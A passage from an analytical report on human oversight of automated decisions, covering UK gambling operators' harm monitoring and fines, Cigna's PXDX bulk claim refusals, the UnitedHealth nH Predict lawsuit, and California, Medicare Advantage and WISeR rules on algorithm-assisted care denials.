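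Other research is less conclusive. Several telephone studies used a style of conversation called motivational interviewing. A review by Yakovenko and colleagues, summarised in the same paper on personalised feedback, found that this approach reduced how often people gambled for up to a year, but reduced their spending only immediately after treatment. *Responsible Gambling Telephone Intervention to High-Risk Gamblers by a State-Owned Gambling Operator* describes a Swedish study that compared customers who took a call with customers the company rang but couldn't reach. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because people who answer may differ from people who don't. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* notes that there are few studies of such calls and that the Norwegian findings need replication.

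The quality of the conversation probably matters too. AG Communications phoned a customer who had lost about £4,500 in two weeks and played for more than three hours at a time. According to the Gambling Commission, the call consisted of closed questions and didn't address the losses or the long sessions. A company could record that call as human contact, but it was very unlike the calls in the Norwegian trial.

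### Profiting from the customers it must restrict

A gambling company earns most from customers who lose heavily, and those are often the customers it has to restrict. *High stakes*, a UK government white paper on gambling reform, said ministers would not permit companies to put commercial objectives ahead of customers' wellbeing. However, the code leaves the company to define a "strong" indicator of harm, and so to decide when it must stop taking a customer's money. Petfre had not clearly defined its strong indicators.

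The code has one check on this, which requires a company to contact or restrict a share of its customers at least equal to the problem gambling rate for its products. If the rate were 3%, a company with 200,000 customers would have to contact or restrict at least 6,000 of them each year. But a pop-up about deposit limits counts towards the total, so the company could show pop-ups to 6,000 people who bet small amounts and do nothing about the customers who lose the most. That would breach other parts of the code, but the total wouldn't show the breach.

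Penalties have not always prevented further failures. According to the Gambling Commission's *£10m fine for online operator Platinum Gaming Limited* (2025), the company behind Unibet's British site had already paid £2.9 million in 2023. One of its customers lost more than £31,000 in nine months and reached a monthly loss limit six times, but the company never contacted the customer about it. Petfre had also paid £2.9 million previously, in 2022, according to the Commission's list of enforcement actions. However, Pierce sees progress across the industry in reducing unchecked high spending, so the penalties may have worked better on other companies.

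The conflict would be smaller if the regulator set a minimum definition of strong indicators. Companies could also separate the staff who review accounts from those responsible for revenue, and make sure nobody's bonus depends on a customer returning.

### What an outside auditor would need

The company has a record of every bet, which gives an auditor an advantage she would lack with a chatbot. She could apply her own definition of a strong indicator to last year's customer accounts and find when each customer first met it. She could then calculate how much the customer lost from that point until the software acted, and until a person made contact. If she used the company's definition instead, she would miss any customers excluded by a high threshold.

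She would need the full histories of a random sample of accounts, including those that the software never flagged, for the reasons that apply to Grow Therapy's unflagged conversations. She would also need to see:

- when each alert, message, block, review and call took place
- how many staff were on duty, and how many reviews were waiting
- the reasons for each decision to take no action, and what the customer lost afterwards
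- how many customers contested a block, and how many succeeded

Some companies may have no process for telling customers about automated decisions and their right to contest them. The Gambling Commission's *NetBet Enterprises Limited Public Statement* (2025) criticised NetBet because its policies didn't explain how it would do this. NetBet paid £650,000 and had to accept an independent audit.

A company's own quality checks are no substitute, as QuinnBet's contained errors and missed some of the problems. The regulator can also be slow to get problems fixed. It assessed Petfre in May and June 2024, but Petfre did not automate its response to strong indicators of harm until December 2025.

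An audit should also test whether the messages and calls work. *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers* (Auer and Griffiths, 2016) randomly selected 17,452 Norsk Tipping players and compared groups that received different kinds of feedback about their gambling. A British company could compare a pop-up with a telephone call in the same way, as long as it still blocked anyone in serious danger.

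### Cost, privacy and unlicensed sites

Reviewing each case and calling the customer would be a substantial cost for a small company. If its software blocked 200 customers a night, and each review and call took half an hour, the work would occupy about 14 people on seven-hour shifts. The company could first call the customers with the strongest indicators of harm, and if it couldn't afford to review them, it could set lower limits on what anyone can lose before a review.

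Monitoring also intrudes on customers' privacy, particularly if the company asks about their income or health. The Gambling Commission limits this by asking companies to act on what they already know, without screening everyone for every kind of vulnerability. The white paper defends adults' freedom to gamble and notes that most gamblers suffer no ill effects. For them, a short block followed by a quick review intrudes much less than a demand for bank statements.

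A harder objection to answer is that blocked customers may move to unlicensed sites, which have no limits and no staff to call them, and lose more than before. A licensed company's records can't show how often this happens, because they look the same whether a customer has stopped gambling or gone elsewhere. To find out, researchers would have to follow up blocked customers or, with their consent, examine their bank payments. If many had moved, that would be a reason to phone customers earlier, before a block becomes necessary, but not a good reason to let them keep losing money on a licensed site.

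## Health insurance: doctors who sign algorithm-assisted refusals

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. This should be a stricter safeguard than Britain's for gamblers, whom software can block before anyone has looked at their accounts. But in 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of America's largest insurers, were signing refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. The reporters relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

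### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

Cigna's system, PXDX (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), used a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepted for each illness. If a claim didn't match the list, software marked it for refusal and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said the medical directors signed these refusals electronically, in bulk. "We literally click and submit," one former employee said, adding that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

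Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and found in his favour, and Cigna eventually paid.

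Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through its PXDX system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes a claim, the same work would have taken 50,000 hours, which is more than 140 doctors working full-time for the two months. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February, which at ten minutes each would have taken her about ten years of full-time work. The 1.2-second average is misleading, because a doctor who signs 50 refusals at once doesn't look at each claim for that long.

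The system saved money because it was fast. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims than to examine them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to PXDX, expecting to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a proper review had cost even $200, the change would have lost money. For claims this small, requiring doctors to read the file would have removed the financial reason to refuse them.

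Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further. It also said the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. That is true of the test in question, although a patient who gets an unexpected bill may avoid later tests.

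Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system with his team, defended it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. That defence is reasonable for simple mismatches. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, also uses software to stop payment of wrongly coded claims, and a doctor would add little by checking each one. But Medicare's software doesn't reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna could have sent patients an automated notice that the test didn't match the diagnosis and invited their doctors to explain. Instead, van Terheyden received a letter in which a doctor appeared to have made a clinical judgement about him. Green's warning that human oversight can make a flawed tool seem acceptable applies here too.

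According to the former employees, Cigna's doctors never saw the patient's record. Automation bias therefore doesn't explain this case well, and training the doctors to be more sceptical would have made no difference.

### The dispute over nH Predict

UnitedHealth faces a different accusation, which it denies. It sells Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that people can choose instead of traditional Medicare. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar earlier patients.

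Suppose the bereaved woman from the opening section breaks her hip at 80, and her plan pays for rehabilitation in a nursing facility. The nH Predict algorithm estimates that she will need 17 days. Many of the patients it compares her with may have gone home to a spouse, but she lives alone. The lawsuit is about who decides whether a patient like her can stay once the estimated time is up.

The plaintiffs are patients and the families of patients who have died. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises their complaint, in which they allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict decide in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who didn't follow it. They say the company knew the tool was inaccurate because patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. They also allege that when a patient won, UnitedHealth promptly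 issued another refusal, so some people eventually gave up. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* adds a claim from the health news site STAT that managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is about four hours for a 17-day stay.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool that helps staff arrange home care or safety equipment before a patient leaves. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator is unsure whether Medicare's criteria cover a patient, one of about 122 physicians reviews the case. UnitedHealth says these physicians consider each patient individually and don't rely on nH Predict.

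Letting coordinators approve but not refuse is sensible because it makes the more harmful decision harder to make. But UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date on which they review a patient's stay. The prediction can therefore influence when a case might go to a physician, even if the physician never sees the prediction. If coordinators also had a target tied to it, they would have a reason to refer the woman on day 17 instead of approving another week. Although EU law doesn't apply, it would be useful to ask here, as the CJEU did in the SCHUFA case, how strongly the final decision draws on the software's output.

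### What the courts have decided

No court has decided whether nH Predict determined any refusal of care. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on these plans. He let two contract claims continue, which concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its policy documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. He also excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's appeals process, because the alleged repeated refusals would have made appealing futile.

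In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs many of the records that would settle the matter (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The company must hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, how much it expected to save, how it evaluated and paid the staff involved, and what its internal AI Review Board found. It doesn't have to disclose the source code.

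The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The finding doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the software and how much to naviHealth, which took over the reviews at the same time. The number of refusals per physician would be more informative, because it would allow the calculation made for Cigna's doctors.

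Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and said it should be ready for trial by December 2027. By August the plaintiffs were arguing that customers overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review UnitedHealth had promised (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices that a company has filed with a regulator. If the plaintiffs' theory succeeds, a company that promises human review and doesn't provide it could owe money even to customers whose care it would still have refused after human review.

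### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

A 90% success rate on appeal shows that nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed, not that nine in ten of all refusals were wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims. Patients appeal 5% of them, the share of PXDX refusals that Cigna expected patients to appeal, and win 80% of those 500 appeals. If every reversal corrects a mistake, 400 of the appealed refusals were wrong. The overall error rate also depends on how many of the 9,500 unappealed refusals were wrong.

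| Share of unappealed refusals that are wrong | Wrong refusals nobody appealed | All wrong refusals | True error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 190 | 590 | 6% |
| 30% | 2,850 | 3,250 | about 33% |
| 80% | 7,600 | 8,000 | 80% |

The insurer would report the same success rate in all three rows. The first or second row may be more realistic than the third, because people with a strong case and a helpful doctor have more reason to appeal. But people with strong cases may also be too ill to appeal.

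Reversals are an imperfect measure of mistakes. An insurer may reverse a reasonable refusal because the patient's doctor has sent new documents. The plaintiffs in Minnesota allege that UnitedHealth pays the few claims that reach the last stages of appeal to end the process, which would also raise the success rate of appeals. An appeal can also leave a mistake uncorrected. Cigna's own doctor upheld its refusal of van Terheyden's claim, but an outsider then found the refusal to be wrong.

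Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, questioned Cigna about PXDX, ProPublica reported. She cited figures in which about 80% of appealed refusals were overturned, and wrote that if these were "at all illustrative" of Cigna's commercial plans, policyholders were paying for care that their insurance should cover. The figures were reason enough to ask questions, but they weren't evidence of how many PXDX refusals were wrong.

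An auditor could estimate how often refusals are wrong by taking a random sample of all refusals, including those that weren't appealed, and having independent doctors review the full records. With 400 cases, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. This would be much easier than looking for missed emergencies in chatbot conversations, because wrong refusals are probably far more common.

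### Who doesn't appeal

American insurers issued more than 49 million refusals in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2% of them, according to federal data cited by PBS. That would be roughly 98,000 appeals. Ill people may well appeal less often than healthy ones, but the figure covers people of all ages and doesn't separate the two groups.

A Medicare Advantage patient has four levels of appeal, and none of the plaintiffs in Minnesota had completed them all. While an appeal is pending, a patient in a nursing facility may have to leave or pay for each further day. She may be in pain, confused by medication or unable to collect records from several doctors, and without a relative to help, she may have nobody to explain the refusal letter. Some patients die before they get an answer. Van Terheyden needed seven months to recover $350, even though he was a physician.

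Small bills also discourage people from appealing. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that insurers know when patients "will grumble but still write a check". A low appeal rate can therefore make a system look accurate when patients have given up.

### What California and Medicare require

In 2024 California passed a law aimed at such systems, Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances. The tool must not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it. The law covers reviews both before and after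 treatment, so it would apply to claims like van Terheyden's if a Californian insurer reviewed them.

Signing a batch of refusals without seeing any records would clearly break Senate Bill 1120. But when ProPublica published its report, California already required insurers to investigate claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively, and the state's former insurance commissioner doubted that a review lasting seconds could comply. A former Cigna executive said the company's lawyers had approved the idea. The new law leaves lawyers less room to approve such reviews, but enforcement still depends on a regulator discovering what the doctors do.

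It probably doesn't help people with Medicare Advantage plans, for the same reason that Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth. Federal rules protect them instead. Since January 2024, these plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal before the plan issues it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, says in its guidance that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long someone will need care, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

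On the seventeenth day, the plan would therefore have to show that the woman with the broken hip no longer met Medicare's criteria, such as needing daily skilled care that she can in practice get only in a facility. The rule doesn't stop the plan from using the prediction to choose when to review her.

### WISeR and vendors paid from savings

Before January 2026, traditional Medicare rarely required doctors to seek approval before treatment. That month, CMS began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, which will run until the end of 2031. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to assess requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as spinal injections and skin substitutes. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients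 and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years.

In the WISeR prior authorization pilot, a licensed clinician must review a request before a company refuses it based on AI, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). Cohere Health, which handles requests in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and never refuses care. But if software approves the easy requests, clinicians see only the requests it didn't approve, and they may start by assuming that something is wrong with them.

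The companies also earn a percentage of the savings, so they have a financial interest in refusing care. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS argues that their incentive is to get each decision right the first time, and says it will monitor refusals and cut payments if it finds problems. CMS also scores the accuracy of decisions and can remove a company that performs badly. Accuracy checks are a good safeguard if CMS looks at a fair sample of refusals. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026) reports that CMS will also penalise high appeal rates. This is a weaker safeguard, because a company could wrongly refuse many patients and avoid the penalty if few of them appealed.

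The first results show that WISeR reduces treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first half of 2026, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other services that needed approval fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). They found no significant change in services that didn't need approval, so the new requirement is the likely cause. Neprash said they can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

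Some of that missing care may never have reached a clinician for review. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, told reporters that he used to drive two and a half hours for each spinal injection. Under WISeR he had to make the trip twice for one injection, and his clinic then wanted him back a third time to fill in a form, but he hasn't gone. Nobody has refused him anything, so there is no decision for a clinician to check or for him to appeal.

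In Texas, government and company officials estimated that only 62% of requests were approved on the first attempt, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered that cites The Washington Post. Not all of the other 38% are final refusals, because a doctor can add missing documents and try again. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, show that within three months CMS had sent queries or demands for corrective plans to at least four of the six companies over problems including delays, technical failures and poor communication with doctors, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

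A committee of the House of Representatives voted in June to cut off WISeR's funding. By the end of the month, the full House had not voted on the measure and no court had halted the programme, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026).

### Testing the rules against Cigna's practice

The table compares what each set of rules would have required of Cigna's doctors.

| Rules | Minimum time per case | Access to the record | Independence from targets | Log of overrides |
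| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1120 | None | Yes: they must consider the patient's history and circumstances | Not addressed | Not required, though regulators can inspect the tool |
| Medicare Advantage | None | Yes: they must consider the history, the doctor's advice and clinical notes | Not addressed | Not required |
| WISeR | None, and slow decisions can reduce the company's pay | They must apply Medicare's coverage criteria to the request | No: the company earns a share of savings | CMS scores accuracy, but override rates aren't public |

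California's law and the Medicare Advantage rules would both have prohibited the practice that Cigna's former employees described, because a doctor can't consider a medical history without seeing it. But a doctor could open each file for ten seconds and claim to have considered it. Requiring a minimum review time would make that harder, though a doctor could leave a file open while doing something else. The minimum would also be too long for some cases and too short for others.

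Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. Neither California's law nor the Medicare Advantage rules explicitly ban such scorecards, but a doctor whose employer measures only speed has little reason to read carefully. An insurer could instead score its doctors on how often an independent reviewer agrees with their decisions in a random sample of cases.

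A log would be the easiest of the four to add. For each refusal, it would record whether the doctor opened the file, for how long, and whether she changed the software's proposed decision. Cigna already counted each doctor's refusals, and reporters used those counts to expose the system after it had been running for more than a decade. A regulator with the right to see the counts could have asked much earlier how one doctor had reviewed 121,000 claims in two months.
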